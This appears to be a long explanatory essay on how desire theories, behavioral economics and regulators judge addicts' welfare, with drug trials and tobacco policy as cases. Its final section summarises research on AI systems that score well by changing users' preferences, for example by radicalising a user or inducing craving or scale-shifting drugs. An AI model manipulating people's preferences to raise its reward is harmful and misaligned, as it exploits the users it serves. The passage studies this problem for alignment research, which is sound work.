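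Parfit calls a theory summative if it adds up desires, counting each fulfilled desire as a gain and each unfulfilled one as a loss, in proportion to its strength. Suppose you satisfy a craving of strength 10 every morning. You also wish every day, with a strength of 2, that you were not addicted, because you dislike the idea of addiction and have to remember to carry your supplies. Each day then adds 8 to your total. Even if your original objection to the injection had a strength of 1,000, the fulfilled cravings would outweigh it after 125 days. The theory therefore implies that the stranger benefited you by making you addicted, and that a second drug with its own craving would benefit you further.

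Parfit finds this implausible, and it is hard to disagree. To explain why the cravings shouldn't count, he considers ignoring any desire that the person would prefer not to have. Frankfurt's distinction would suggest roughly this rule, but Parfit shows that the rule fails. Someone in great pain very strongly wants the pain to end. They would also prefer not to have this desire, since they would not have it if they weren't in pain. If unwanted desires do not count, it cannot be bad for them to be in pain, which is absurd. The objection also applies to real addiction. A heroin user in withdrawal may hate wanting the drug, but an observer who ignored the desire for that reason would also have to ignore the wish for the sickness to end.

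Parfit favors counting only global preferences, which are about a person's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Before being injected with an addictive drug, you would prefer not to become addicted, and afterwards you would prefer to be cured, so on this view the addiction makes your life worse. The morning cravings do not need to be counted separately because you took them into account when you formed your global preferences.

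An older worry about desire theories is that they imply you could benefit people by torturing them and then stopping, because this would fulfill their strongest desire. The blog post *global preferences* (2005) points out that a summative theory can answer this worry, because the victim also had a strong desire not to be tortured. Parfit's drug example is harder to answer because most people have only a moderate desire not to be addicted to something harmless, and the craving is much stronger.

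Global preferences give a clear answer here because the addicted person in Parfit's example regrets the addiction. The answer is less clear if the drug changes the regret. Parfit discusses a choice between going to a party and staying at home to read *King Lear*, in which he would be glad of whichever he chose. If he counted only the preferences he ended up with, each evening would be better than the other. So he also counts the preferences he would have had if he had chosen differently, and compares their strength. If he would be mildly glad to have gone to the party but very glad to have read the play, reading the play is the better evening.

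Comparing strengths seems fine for evenings, but a drug could make people ecstatic about being addicted, so that they are glad of it with a strength of 9. Without the injection, they would be glad not to be addicted with a strength of only 2, as most of us are when we think about it. Comparing these strengths implies that the addicted life is better. The morning cravings no longer distort the sum, but a drug that can produce a strong global preference distorts the result in the same way.

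### What a fully informed person would want

People who are glad of their addiction may be missing something. The economist John Harsanyi distinguished manifest preferences, which people show in their behaviour, from true preferences, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. He thought judgements about social welfare should rest on true preferences.

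This works well when the problem is ignorance, as it was for the buyer who received chalk instead of heroin. The requirement about states of mind causes more trouble. The buprenorphine patients put a higher price on the same dose when craving it than when satisfied. Most people would say the satisfied patient is better placed to choose, but a craving patient could reply, with some support from that experiment, that the satisfied one has forgotten what craving is like. If a doctor has to decide which state of mind is right, the patient's "true" preferences will partly depend on the doctor's opinion of craving.

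Another problem is that a person's informed preferences can depend on when they are asked. Parfit quotes an earlier account by Henry Sidgwick, on which a person's good is what they would now desire if they accurately foresaw, and fully imagined, the consequences of everything they could do. The word "now" matters for addiction because a fully informed person may reject heroin before the injection and, if the drug has changed what they care about, prefer the addicted life after it. Information can resolve a conflict between the earlier and later preferences if it comes from ignorance, but not if it comes from the drug changing what the person wants.

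Even a fully informed preference can be odd. John Rawls imagined a man who wants to spend his life counting the blades of grass in different lawns. In Parfit's version, the man knows that he could instead make great progress in applied mathematics, but he still prefers counting grass. Parfit also imagines someone who, knowing all the alternatives, would most like to secretly cause other people as much pain as possible. Parfit rejects the defence that real people never want such things once they know the facts, because anyone who agrees that the imaginary man's preference might be bad for him has already given up the theory.

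Sidgwick himself gave up this view and concluded that what is good for a person is what they would desire if their desires were in harmony with reason. Others say that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Parfit suggests that the bad things might include manipulation and the loss of liberty or dignity. By that standard, a forced injection is clearly bad for a person, even if the drug makes them glad of their addiction. But this judgment depends on whoever wrote the list of good and bad things rather than on the person's preferences.

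### Preferences that a substance caused

A simpler rule would be to discard every preference that a substance produced. The injection caused the desire for heroin, so an observer should ignore it and go by what the person wanted before. The rule handles the drug that makes people endorse their own addiction, because the drug causes both the endorsement and the craving. It also handles the drug that makes them ecstatic, and it resembles Armstrong's correction to the AI in his heroin model.

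Some drugs, however, make people want a drug less. Semaglutide is a treatment for diabetes and obesity that mimics the gut hormone GLP-1, and some patients taking it for those conditions found they were drinking less alcohol. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues tested this on 48 people with alcohol use disorder (*Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, 2025). They recruited only people who were not seeking treatment, and excluded anyone actively trying to cut down. Half of the volunteers had weekly injections of semaglutide and half had a placebo.

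After eight weeks, the researchers served the volunteers their favourite drink in a laboratory. The volunteers could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes before starting, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Those on semaglutide drank less, although only 25 people provided complete data on this, partly because some chose not to drink at all. The drug did not affect whether people drank or how long they waited. In daily life, the semaglutide group reported less craving and had fewer drinks on the days they drank. They did not drink on fewer days, and the fall in their average drinks per calendar day was not statistically significant.

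*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder* (Klausen, Justesen and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial with a higher dose. The 108 patients in Copenhagen all had obesity and wanted help with their drinking. They were all offered talking therapy throughout the 26-week trial, so the placebo group improved as well.

| Change over 26 weeks | Semaglutide | Placebo |
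|---|---|---|
| Share of days with heavy drinking | −41.1 percentage points | −26.4 percentage points |
| Craving, on a scale from 0 to 30 | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Alcohol marker in the blood (µmol/L) | −0.24 | 0.00 |

The blood marker matters because the first two results depend on what patients reported, and many could probably guess which injection they were getting. Nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group. If nausea had put people off alcohol, the drug would have worked more by penalizing drinking than by changing what they wanted. Klausen and colleagues think this is unlikely because the stomach symptoms were mostly temporary.

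Results for the tablet form look more mixed. CU Anschutz's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Alcohol Use?* (2026) reports fewer heavy drinking days and weaker everyday cravings in an eight-week trial of 50 people who wanted treatment. Hedrih's *Semaglutide might reduce how much people with alcohol use disorder drink* (2026), which appears to describe the same trial, reports that the drug missed its main target and that people did not drink less often. It is too early to say how well semaglutide works. But the case against the rule requires only that a drug reduce some people's desire for alcohol, and the trials make it likely that semaglutide does.

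An observer who followed the rule would set aside the Copenhagen patients' weaker desire for alcohol, because a substance produced it, and treat their earlier craving as better evidence of what they valued. That would misread these patients, who had come for help with the craving. It would also apply the rule inconsistently. Alcohol is a substance too, so if repeated drinking produced the craving, the observer must discard both the craving and the weaker desire that replaced it. The patients were 52 on average, and to find preferences about alcohol that no substance had influenced, the observer might have to ask what they wanted before their first drink, perhaps as teenagers.

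Semaglutide only takes a desire away, whereas heroin adds one, but this difference does not seem enough to separate the two cases, since a drug that took away someone's love of music would also only take a desire away. Watson makes a similar point about food, that most people would feel they had lost something if they never felt hungry again and lived on tasteless capsules. Semaglutide can have a somewhat similar side effect, and 35% of the Copenhagen patients on it reported a loss of appetite. Some of them may have welcomed this because they were also trying to lose weight, but a person who loved eating might not.

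The rule also singles out substances for no obvious reason. Watson describes people whose upbringing left them averse to divorce, even though they see no justification for staying married. That aversion may be as foreign to their values as any craving, though no substance caused it. People may therefore want to lose a preference that came from ordinary life, just as they can be right to keep one that a substance produced.

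### Consent, reversibility and agreement before and after

The Copenhagen patients agreed to take semaglutide, but the person in the heroin example did not agree to the injection. Klausen and colleagues required patients to have a breath alcohol level below 0.5‰ before they signed the consent form, so patients were sober when they made decisions about their later drinking. It would be wrong to inject someone against their will with a drug that makes them endorse it, because they would endorse it only after the injection, which is too late to count as consent.

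Choosing to take a drug is weak evidence that the resulting change is good for someone. Many people who try heroin choose to, and some later wish they hadn't. Agreeing to take a drug also doesn't always mean agreeing to what it does to one's desires. Hendershot's volunteers agreed to have the injections, but they had not been trying to drink less. Many people now take these GLP-1 drugs for their weight or diabetes and change their drinking as a side effect. *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit* (Gray, 2026) reports a survey in which nearly half of those who drank when they started the drugs said they had cut back within three months. The survey had no placebo group, so it can't show how many would have cut back anyway. If those who cut back are happy with the result, few people would insist that their earlier desire to drink was the authentic one.

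Reversibility would help, because people who can undo a change can compare life with and without it. Patients can stop having weekly injections, but their earlier desires may not return. According to AJMC (2026), the Copenhagen trial collected no data on drinking after it ended. Reversibility also doesn't make a change good. A person who is drugged for one night against their will has grounds for complaint even if they are back to normal by morning, and a treatment that ended someone's craving might be better for being permanent. A drug that makes people glad to be addicted could also be easy to reverse, but they might never ask for that.

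A more promising condition is that the person favours the change both before and after it happens. This builds on Parfit's example, in which the person opposes the addiction at both times.

| Change | The person's view beforehand | The person's view afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Parfit's addictive drug | Against | Against |
| Semaglutide for someone who wants to drink less | For | For, if they are glad of the result |
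| A first use of heroin that the person comes to regret | For | Against |
| A forced injection that makes people glad to be addicted | Against | For |
| A forced cure that leaves a willing addict glad to be sober | Against | For |

When the two views agree, an observer does not have to decide which has authority. The second row would separate semaglutide from heroin without referring to chemistry, though using it requires evidence about how patients feel later. The Copenhagen trial provides some. Patients on semaglutide reported better general and psychological health than those on placebo, but their overall quality of life did not improve more than the placebo group's. Five people in the placebo group left the trial after getting a prescription for semaglutide, although they may have wanted it to lose weight.

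Agreement between a person's views before and after taking a drug is not quite enough, because someone else could produce both views. A dealer might first persuade a lonely teenager that heroin is the only thing worth having, and then supply a drug that keeps the teenager convinced. Causal history therefore matters after all, since an observer would have to look at how the earlier view came about. But this history is suspicious because the dealer manipulated the teenager, which could happen without any drug.

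The last two rows of the table are harder because in both, someone changes a person against their will and the person is glad of it afterwards. An observer who requires consent will refuse to make either change, while one who trusts the person's later view will make both. Anyone who would force the cure on a willing addict, but not the injection on a sober person, has to claim that a life without heroin is better for them, and that claim can't be derived from either person's preferences.

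## Inferring what drug users value from more than their choices

The claim that a particular heroin user would be better off without the drug needs evidence about that user beyond a list of purchases. Economists have tried to get better evidence by discarding the choices they trust least, offering people contracts that penalise drug use, and asking people how happy they are. Regulators have also had to decide how much pleasure a smoker loses by quitting.

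### Discarding suspect choices

When someone's choices conflict, an economist can still use the ones that don't. In the framework of Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, one option ranks above another only if the person never chooses the other when both are available. They write this as $x\,P^*\,y$. If the person sometimes picks $x$ and sometimes $y$, the two options stay unranked. (Bernheim and Rangel also built the model of addiction with hot and cold modes.)

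To apply this, the economist has to separate the options from the conditions under which the person chooses. In the 2008 working paper, Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that somebody else, a planner, decides on the person's behalf. A red car is red whoever picks it, so colour belongs to the option. The time of the decision refers to the chooser, and Bernheim and Rangel call features like this ancillary conditions. Ancillary conditions may change what a person does, but the planner would not treat them as part of what the person gets.

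Suppose a heroin user decides each morning, when calm, not to use that evening. In the evening, the user craves heroin and takes it. Both decisions are about whether to take the same dose at the same hour.

| Choices that count | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Morning and evening | None |
| Morning only | Abstaining above using |
| Evening only | Using above abstaining |

More data would not help. If someone refused heroin on a thousand mornings and bought it on one evening, we still couldn't rank heroin and abstinence, because "never" allows no exceptions.

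The framework can still rank other things. If the user never takes a used needle when a clean one is available, then using with a clean needle ranks above using with a dirty one, and a needle exchange makes the user better off whether or not heroin does. The framework also works well for the buprenorphine patients. A patient with the median valuations of a later dose, $60 when craving and $35 when satisfied, would always choose the dose over $30 and $70 over the dose. The framework can't rank the dose against amounts between $35 and $60, so it gives that range as the dose's value.

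Those patients chose in different states but would receive the dose in the same one. If a patient instead chose between money and heroin to be received immediately, craving would affect how the dose felt as well as which option the patient chose. Bernheim and Rangel treat hunger as relevant to welfare because a meal is worth more to a hungry person. If craving is like hunger in this respect, heroin during a craving and heroin without one are different options. A patient's choices in the two states then don't conflict, but they also don't show whether it is better to be craving or calm.

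One attraction of $P^*$ is that its rankings never form a circle. Suppose $a$ ranked above $b$, $b$ above $c$, and $c$ above $a$. A person offered all three could not choose any of them, because each would rank below another available option. But people do choose something, so the circle is impossible. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that no other criterion that respects every choice can rank more options than $P^*$.

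Respecting every choice is also the framework's main limitation here. As long as the evening choice counts, nobody can say that the user would have been better off abstaining. Asking the user which choices should count doesn't solve the problem, because they would have to answer before the evening, away from the drug, and the dispute is about whether choices made away from the drug deserve more weight. Bernheim and Rangel conclude that choices alone cannot settle that dispute.

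Bernheim and Rangel propose excluding a choice when other evidence shows that the person misunderstood the options. Suppose someone chooses one thing after hearing the options described and another after reading about them in a dark room. Most people would trust the first choice. Similarly, American visitors to Britain who look left and step into traffic have not shown that they prefer to be hit by a car. For addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argue that drugs cause the brain to forecast rewards incorrectly in the presence of drug-related cues. They would therefore exclude choices made near those cues and use others, such as commitments made in advance.

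The test of misunderstanding works well for the pedestrian but less well for the man who rushed out to find heroin knowing it was disastrous for him, since he understood his options. Bernheim and Rangel allow in a footnote that impairments might also stop people from doing what they want to do. But to apply that to the man, an observer would already have to know what he wanted to do.

Bernheim and Rangel also consider keeping the choices that fit together and ignoring isolated anomalies. They point out that any behaviour looks coherent if you examine a small enough part of it. If someone craves heroin for most of the day, this method might treat their refusals to take it as the anomalies.

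Excluding choices can also leave too little evidence. If an injection permanently changed how a person evaluates heroin, all their later choices would be suspect. Bernheim and Rangel suggest using the choices of similar people whose judgement is sound. If the person's feelings are abnormal too, they say we should instead predict what a clear-headed person with the same feelings would choose. A clear-headed person in heroin withdrawal might well choose another dose, but that would not show whether the original injection had been good for them.

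*Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim 2008) offers three possible reasons to respect people's choices: choices may be good proxies for well-being, a general policy of deferring to them may lead to better government, or choice may matter in itself. For drugs, the second reason is perhaps the strongest, because officials might badly misuse a power to overrule people. But it only supports limiting what governments may do to a heroin user, and doesn't show that heroin is good for the user.

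### Mistakes that leave no conflict

If a person makes the same mistake every time, an economist will find no conflict among their choices. *Behavioral Decisions and Welfare* (Dalton and Ghosal, 2011) illustrates this with a drinker whose well-being depends both on whether they drink and on whether they are drunk or sober.

| | Drunk | Sober |
|---|---|---|
| Drinks | −1 | 1 |
| Does not drink | −2 | 0 |

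Drinking leads to being drunk, so the drinker would do better not to drink, which gives 0 rather than −1. But this drinker takes their present state as given, and in either column drinking is better by 1. They therefore drink whenever alcohol is available and always end up at −1. Under $P^*$, drinking therefore ranks above not drinking.

Dalton and Ghosal object that a criterion that never overrules choice will endorse any error people make consistently. This is right if every choice counts. Bernheim and Rangel, who list false forecasts among their grounds for excluding a choice, could reply that someone who wrongly predicts the consequences of drinking has misunderstood the options, so an economist should exclude the choice. But the evidence for excluding it would again have to come from outside the record of choices, and if the drinker always makes this mistake, there may be no better choice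 to use instead.

Dalton and Ghosal propose a way to detect some mistakes using choices alone. A smoker first chooses between a restaurant where nobody may smoke and one that admits only smokers. On another occasion, the smoker eats in a restaurant where smoking is optional and decides whether to smoke. According to Dalton and Ghosal, someone who picks the smoke-free restaurant but smokes when it is optional failed to take full account of the consequences at least once, so one of the two choices was against their interests, though the test doesn't show which.

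The inference also depends on the assumed model of choice. In Gul and Pesendorfer's account of temptation, the heavy smoker has a utility of 10 when no cigarettes are available and 7 when they can smoke or abstain, because resisting would take too much effort. Their utility would also be 7 if smoking were compulsory. This smoker would choose the smoke-free restaurant and smoke in the mixed one without making a mistake. The pair of choices is therefore good evidence that the availability of cigarettes affects the smoker, but weaker evidence of an error.

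### When choosing affects how people feel

People may feel guilty, proud or anxious about a decision because they made it themselves. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024), in *Welfare and the Act of Choosing*, argue that these feelings undermine the use of someone's choices to decide what others should do for them. A heroin user might sincerely refuse a place in a clinic every time it was offered, because accepting would feel like admitting defeat, but be relieved if a doctor simply arranged it.

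Asking the user whether to hand the decision to a doctor would not reveal this, for the reason Kőszegi and Rabin gave. Handing it over is also a decision, and could feel just as much like defeat. Bernheim and colleagues prove that adding layers of choice, such as choosing who will choose the doctor, does not help unless the economist assumes that feelings about choosing stop mattering at some layer. Choices at or below that layer cannot test this assumption.

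They therefore combine choices with reports of feelings. In an online experiment, participants divided money with a partner. In a typical decision, they chose between keeping $2 while the partner got 50 cents and keeping $4 while the partner got nothing. In other rounds, a computer imposed the division. For each outcome, participants rated their guilt, pride, financial satisfaction, sense of fairness, sense of unfairness, happiness and overall satisfaction on five-point scales. The researchers used the participants' choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feeling, then applied those weights to the feelings participants reported when the computer had decided.

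Participants did better by this measure when the computer picked a division than when they picked the same one themselves. The difference was larger for less equal divisions, presumably because participants felt less guilty when the computer chose. Judging by their choices would therefore exaggerate how much they would gain from having a fair division imposed on them, and could even lead to imposing the wrong division.

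This method could in principle compare a treatment that a heroin user chooses with one that a doctor imposes. But the ratings must together cover every feeling that influences the choice, and for drug use they may not. No rating of feelings would explain why some volunteers in the morphine experiment worked for a dose they did not report feeling. The method also estimates the weights from people's choices, so if craving makes someone give too much weight to relief, the estimates will include the excess. Bernheim and colleagues tested their method on a decision about money, where both problems are probably much smaller.

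### What people pay to restrain themselves

Researchers have also offered drug users real commitment contracts. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010), in *Put Your Money Where Your Butt Is*, tested one with smokers in the Philippines. Smokers who signed the contract deposited money in a savings account for six months and then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed; otherwise it went to charity.

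The researchers offered the contract to randomly chosen smokers, and 11% of them signed it. Those offered it were 3 percentage points more likely to pass the test at six months than smokers who weren't. If the offer helped only those who signed, it raised their chance of passing by about 27 points.

The difference persisted in surprise tests at twelve months, when no deposit was at stake. Smokers who had quit only to avoid losing their deposit could have started again by then, so the fact that they stayed off cigarettes suggests that some of them still favoured the change after making it. This is not proof, since nicotine craving may also have weakened, and people do not always return to something they miss.

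Schilbach's *Alcohol and Self-Control* (2019) found much greater demand for commitment among 229 cycle-rickshaw drivers in Chennai, India. During the three-week experiment, some drivers received payments that depended on passing a breath test for alcohol. When the drivers could choose between these payments and unconditional ones, a majority were willing to give up substantial sums to have their pay depend on sobriety.

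Schilbach also assigned sobriety payments at random. The payments reduced daytime drinking but left total drinking unchanged. He found no evidence that the drivers worked or earned significantly more, although their savings rose by 50%. The drivers' behavior under the contract fits a limited aim, such as staying sober until the evening. An observer who knew only that they paid for sobriety might have concluded that they wanted to give up alcohol.

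The offers in the two experiments were very different, so we can't infer that most Indian drivers want to drink less while most Filipino smokers want to smoke. A smoker who failed the test lost their own savings, while a driver who failed only missed a payment. A person's decision about a contract depends on its terms and their chance of success, as well as on what they want.

We can infer little from a smoker's refusal to sign a contract to quit. Suppose the contract requires a deposit worth 20 units of well-being, which the smoker loses if they fail to quit. The value of signing is the increase in their chance of quitting times the value of quitting, minus the expected loss of the deposit.

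| Smoker | Value of quitting | Expected chance without contract | Expected chance with contract | Value of signing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants very much to quit | 50 | 10% | 40% | 15 − 12 = 3 |
| Wants to quit, but less strongly | 30 | 10% | 40% | 9 − 12 = −3 |
| Wants to quit and is sure of succeeding alone | 50 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Wants to go on smoking | −30 | 0% | 0% | −20 |

Only the smoker in the top row has a reason to sign. The second smoker wants to quit but expects that they would probably fail and lose the deposit. The third would gain nothing by signing, so even the trip to the bank puts them off. Yet this person may need the contract most, if they are as overconfident as the high-school seniors who expected to stop smoking and didn't. Other smokers may have no savings to deposit, or may distrust the bank. An observer who took every refusal as a wish to smoke would be wrong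 about two of the three people in the table who refuse.

Signing the contract is better evidence, but it mainly shows that the person has conflicting preferences. An economist who gives that choice priority over the later choice to smoke has to assume that the calmer choice has more authority.

The success of a voluntary contract also doesn't justify a compulsory one. Bernheim and colleagues ran surveys about measures to strengthen people's self-control, including larger penalties for withdrawing retirement savings early. People expected to feel better and benefit more if taking part was voluntary. The drivers in Chennai may have been paying partly for the chance to set a rule for themselves.

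### Asking smokers how happy they are

Rational addiction and present bias imply different answers to whether a cigarette tax helps smokers. *Do Cigarette Taxes Make Smokers Happier?* (Gruber and Mullainathan, 2005) tries to decide between them with direct reports of happiness, matching cigarette taxes to surveys in the United States and Canada. Since taxes might rise when people are becoming happier for other reasons, it compares people likely to be smokers with everyone else.

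In both countries, higher taxes made the likely smokers happier relative to other people. This is hard to reconcile with the theory of rational addiction, in which a smoker can only lose from paying more, and it supports the view that some smokers value a tax as self-control. But the likely smokers also include people who had quit or never started. The group's average happiness could rise because the tax helped those people, even if it made those who kept smoking poorer and no happier.

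Reports of happiness have an advantage over any record of choices because researchers can compare reports people make in different states, such as before and after taking a drug. A person's choices after an injection of heroin don't show whether the injection was good for them. If they rated their well-being as 7 before the injection and 4 a month later, that would be some evidence that it was bad for them.

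It would be conclusive only if the person used the scale in the same way on both occasions. Suppose a report $r$ is the sum of actual well-being $W$ and a shift $s$ in how someone uses the scale. Then

$$r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}} = (W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}) + (s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}}).$$

A drug that made people describe any life as wonderful would raise $s$ without changing $W$. An AI system that maximised reported happiness would have a reason to administer it. Researchers can look for such shifts, for example by asking the person's family or checking whether they are eating and sleeping, but must then decide how much those things matter to well-being.

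Bernheim and colleagues raise a different objection, which applies even to people who have taken no drugs. A person might rate their hunger 3 and their tiredness 6, where higher numbers mean feeling better, then answer 4 when asked how happy they are and 5 when asked how satisfied they are. The first answer gives hunger twice the weight of tiredness, and the second does the reverse. Bernheim and colleagues attribute the difference to what the person associates with the words "happy" and "satisfied", and see no reason to treat either set of weights as the right one. Someone in their first week without cigarettes could similarly feel proud but restless, and give different answers about how quitting was going.

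In the experiment on dividing money, neither happiness nor satisfaction fully accounted for participants' choices, and other feelings still helped to predict them. Bernheim and colleagues take this as evidence that people want more than happiness. That inference is reasonable for a calm decision about a few dollars. It would be much weaker for someone craving heroin, because their choices might depart from what makes them happy as a result of the drug's distorting effect. An economist who uses choices to correct reports of happiness has to trust the choices, but with addiction both the reports and the choices may be wrong.

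### Putting a value on lost pleasure

Governments sometimes have to quantify these uncertainties. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to estimate the costs and benefits of its major rules, and in 2011 it did so for graphic warning labels on cigarette packs. It calculated the value of the health people would gain if the labels led them not to smoke, then halved that figure to allow for the pleasure they would lose. In 2014, when it proposed to extend its authority to other tobacco products, including e-cigarettes, it reduced the value of the health gains by about 70%.

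These reductions follow from treating purchases as evidence of pleasure. Suppose smoking does 100 units of harm to a smoker's health, and the smoker takes 70 of these into account. If the smoker is only just willing to smoke, and we ignore the price of cigarettes, the pleasure must be worth about 70. When a warning label leads this person to quit, they gain 100 in health and lose 70 in pleasure, so the net benefit is 30. A smoker who took all the harm into account would gain nothing by quitting, as Becker and Murphy's theory implies.

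Frank Chaloupka and colleagues (2015), in *An Evaluation of the FDA's Analysis of the Costs and Benefits of the Graphic Warning Label Regulation*, argued that the FDA had substantially underestimated the labels' benefits and overestimated their costs. The group included Jonathan Gruber, who had also worked on the present-bias model of smoking and the study of cigarette taxes. One of their main objections was that most smokers start before adulthood and later regret it, so their purchases are not the informed choices that the method assumes.

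This objection does not show that lost pleasure is zero. In Gruber and Köszegi's model with a monthly present-bias factor of 0.9, smokers still take nine-tenths of the future harm into account. If their purchases otherwise measured pleasure accurately, a smoker on the margin would lose about 90 units of pleasure for every 100 gained in health. Justifying a smaller deduction from the health gain requires a stronger claim, such as that part of what smokers pay for is wanting without liking. If 50 of the 70 units in the example came from sensitised wanting, a smoker who quit would lose only 20 units of pleasure, and the net benefit would be 80. The size of the deduction therefore depends on how much of a smoker's willingness to pay reflects enjoyment, which we cannot learn from sales figures.

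In January 2025 the FDA proposed limiting the nicotine in cigarettes and certain other burned tobacco products to make them less addictive (*Tobacco Product Standard for Nicotine Yield of Cigarettes*, 2025). According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *FDA Seeks Comments on its Proposed Rule on Tobacco Product Standard* (2025), this would make it easier for addicted people to quit if they wish to. This rationale appeals to what smokers want for themselves, so it gives their wish to quit more weight than their daily purchases.

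The proposal would not take effect until two years after the agency published a final rule. The agency was still collecting comments in March 2025, so no limit could take effect before 2027. According to Bloomberg Government's *Tobacco Industry Fights Biden’s Proposed Cigarette Nicotine Cut*, cigarette companies have objected that the proposed maximum of 0.70 milligrams of nicotine per gram of tobacco is effectively zero, which the law forbids the agency to require. Earlier, in October 2018, the heads of the health department and the FDA called nicotine reduction their top priority for tobacco, but the administration publicly did little or nothing about it afterwards, according to an analysis published by the Food and Drug Law Institute.

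Under a nicotine limit, someone who has tried for years to quit might lose some pleasure but be glad of the help quitting, while a contented smoker would lose pleasure without wanting the help. Anyone estimating the lost pleasure for the whole population would have to distinguish these two smokers, even though they may buy the same number of packs.

The calculation is different again for a teenager who would have become addicted without the limit. An addicted smoker may pay a lot for a cigarette because it relieves withdrawal. The teenager has no withdrawal to relieve, so the limit doesn't deprive them of that benefit. If the agency valued the teenager's lost pleasure at what addicted smokers will pay, it would overstate the loss by including relief the teenager never needed.

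## AI systems that change the preferences they learn from

A limit on nicotine would change what some future smokers want as well as what they can buy. An AI system could also change people's preferences while learning from them, which makes misreading those preferences more dangerous. If an economist mistakes craving for enjoyment, the estimate of smokers' welfare is wrong, but the smokers carry on as before. If an AI makes the same mistake and engineers train it to satisfy the preferences it infers, it can score well by causing cravings. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

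### Rewards that depend on the person's state

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, model this situation as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has states, actions, a probability for each move from one state to another, and a single reward function. The dynamic version adds a set of cognitive states, written $\theta$. A cognitive state covers everything that affects how a person evaluates things, including moods and beliefs as well as preferences, and each one has its own reward function $R_\theta$. The AI's action $a_t$ can change both the state of the world $s$ and the state of the person, with probabilities

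$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

For heroin, $\theta$ would include whether the person is addicted, and an injection would change it.

In their main example, an AI chooses what to show a man called Bob. If it shows him conspiracy theories, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step, and if it does nothing, he has his ordinary views. How Bob evaluates each action depends on which views he holds.

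| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob with his ordinary views | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

With his ordinary views, Bob wants the AI never to show him this material, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, but as a conspiracy theorist he would want the AI always to show it. No policy is best by both reward functions, and Carroll and colleagues call such cases normatively ambiguous.

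One way to choose a policy is to score each moment by the preferences Bob has at that moment and add up the scores. Suppose he starts with his ordinary views and the AI acts for $H$ steps. Then the totals are

$$\text{always show: } -100 + 100(H-1), \qquad \text{always do nothing: } 10H.$$

Over two steps, the AI scores 0 for showing Bob the theories and 20 for doing nothing. Over three steps, it scores 100 for showing them and 30 for doing nothing, and the gap keeps growing with more steps. The AI therefore turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have much the same objective, because a click reflects what the user wants at the time of the click.

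They also prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions and a change the AI cannot undo. If the person's average reward after the change can be higher than the best average without it, influencing the person becomes optimal over a long enough horizon. The later rewards eventually outweigh a single objection at the start, however strong, as the daily cravings did in Parfit's drug example.

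The calculation for Bob also compares rewards between his two states, but his behaviour cannot justify that comparison. If we subtract 100 from both numbers in the conspiracy theorist's row, he still prefers the theories by 200 and would behave the same way. However, the reward for each later step falls from 100 to 0, so influencing him never increases the total reward. The constant we subtracted is the one that behaviour left undetermined in the heroin model. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that philosophers and economists dispute whether anyone can compare a person's evaluations at different times in this way.

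### Eight objectives and their faults

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that an engineer might give the AI. They differ mainly in which of the person's preferences count.

| Objective | Preferences that count | Best action if Bob starts with his ordinary views | Main fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those he has at each moment | Show the theories, if there are more than two steps | Favours changing people into someone easier to satisfy |
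| Final reward | Those he has at the end | Show the theories, even with only one step | Ignores any objection he had before the change |
| Initial reward | Those he has at the start | Do nothing | Locks in early preferences and may make his later self miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | Those he would have had without the AI | Do nothing | Gives no weight to better preferences the AI could help him form, and can still cause unwelcome influence |
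| Constrained real-time reward | Those he has at each moment, but the AI may not alter how they develop | Do nothing | May rule out almost everything useful |
| Myopic reward | Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Do nothing | Misses later harm and makes the AI less capable |
| Privileged reward | One set that somebody has chosen as correct | Depends on the set chosen | Requires a value judgement, and may still change him in ways that set does not favour |
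| ParetoUD | Every set he could come to have | Do nothing | Often permits only inaction |

Subtracting 100 from the conspiracy theorist's row would reverse the recommended action under the first two objectives but not affect it under the other six, because the AI can gain by moving Bob from one scale to the other only under the first two.

Most of the objectives that leave Bob alone fail in other cases. In an example adapted from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An AI that maximised his initial preferences would push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would by then be losing 10 units of reward at every step. Maximising the natural shifts reward has the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the AI.

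Planning only one step ahead stops the AI from converting Bob, since the immediate penalty is 100. But it encourages clickbait, which pleases people briefly and then makes them distrust everything the system recommends. Planning further ahead would take that distrust into account. Engineers therefore can't remove harmful influence simply by making the planning horizon shorter or longer.

ParetoUD resembles the condition that a person should favour a change both before and after it. The AI may act only if the result scores at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person could come to have. Among the policies that pass, it picks one for which any alternative that scores higher under one reward function scores lower under another. This would forbid an injection that makes people glad to be addicted, because the person objects beforehand. It also avoids the problem of the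 missing constant, because it uses each reward function only to compare the AI's policy with inaction.

But "could come to have" includes preferences that the AI itself could produce. Suppose an AI is helping someone stop drinking, but could instead have turned them into an enthusiastic drinker. That drinker would object to the help, so the rule forbids it, even if the person never becomes one. The more ways an AI can change people, the more hypothetical objectors it has to satisfy before it can help anyone.

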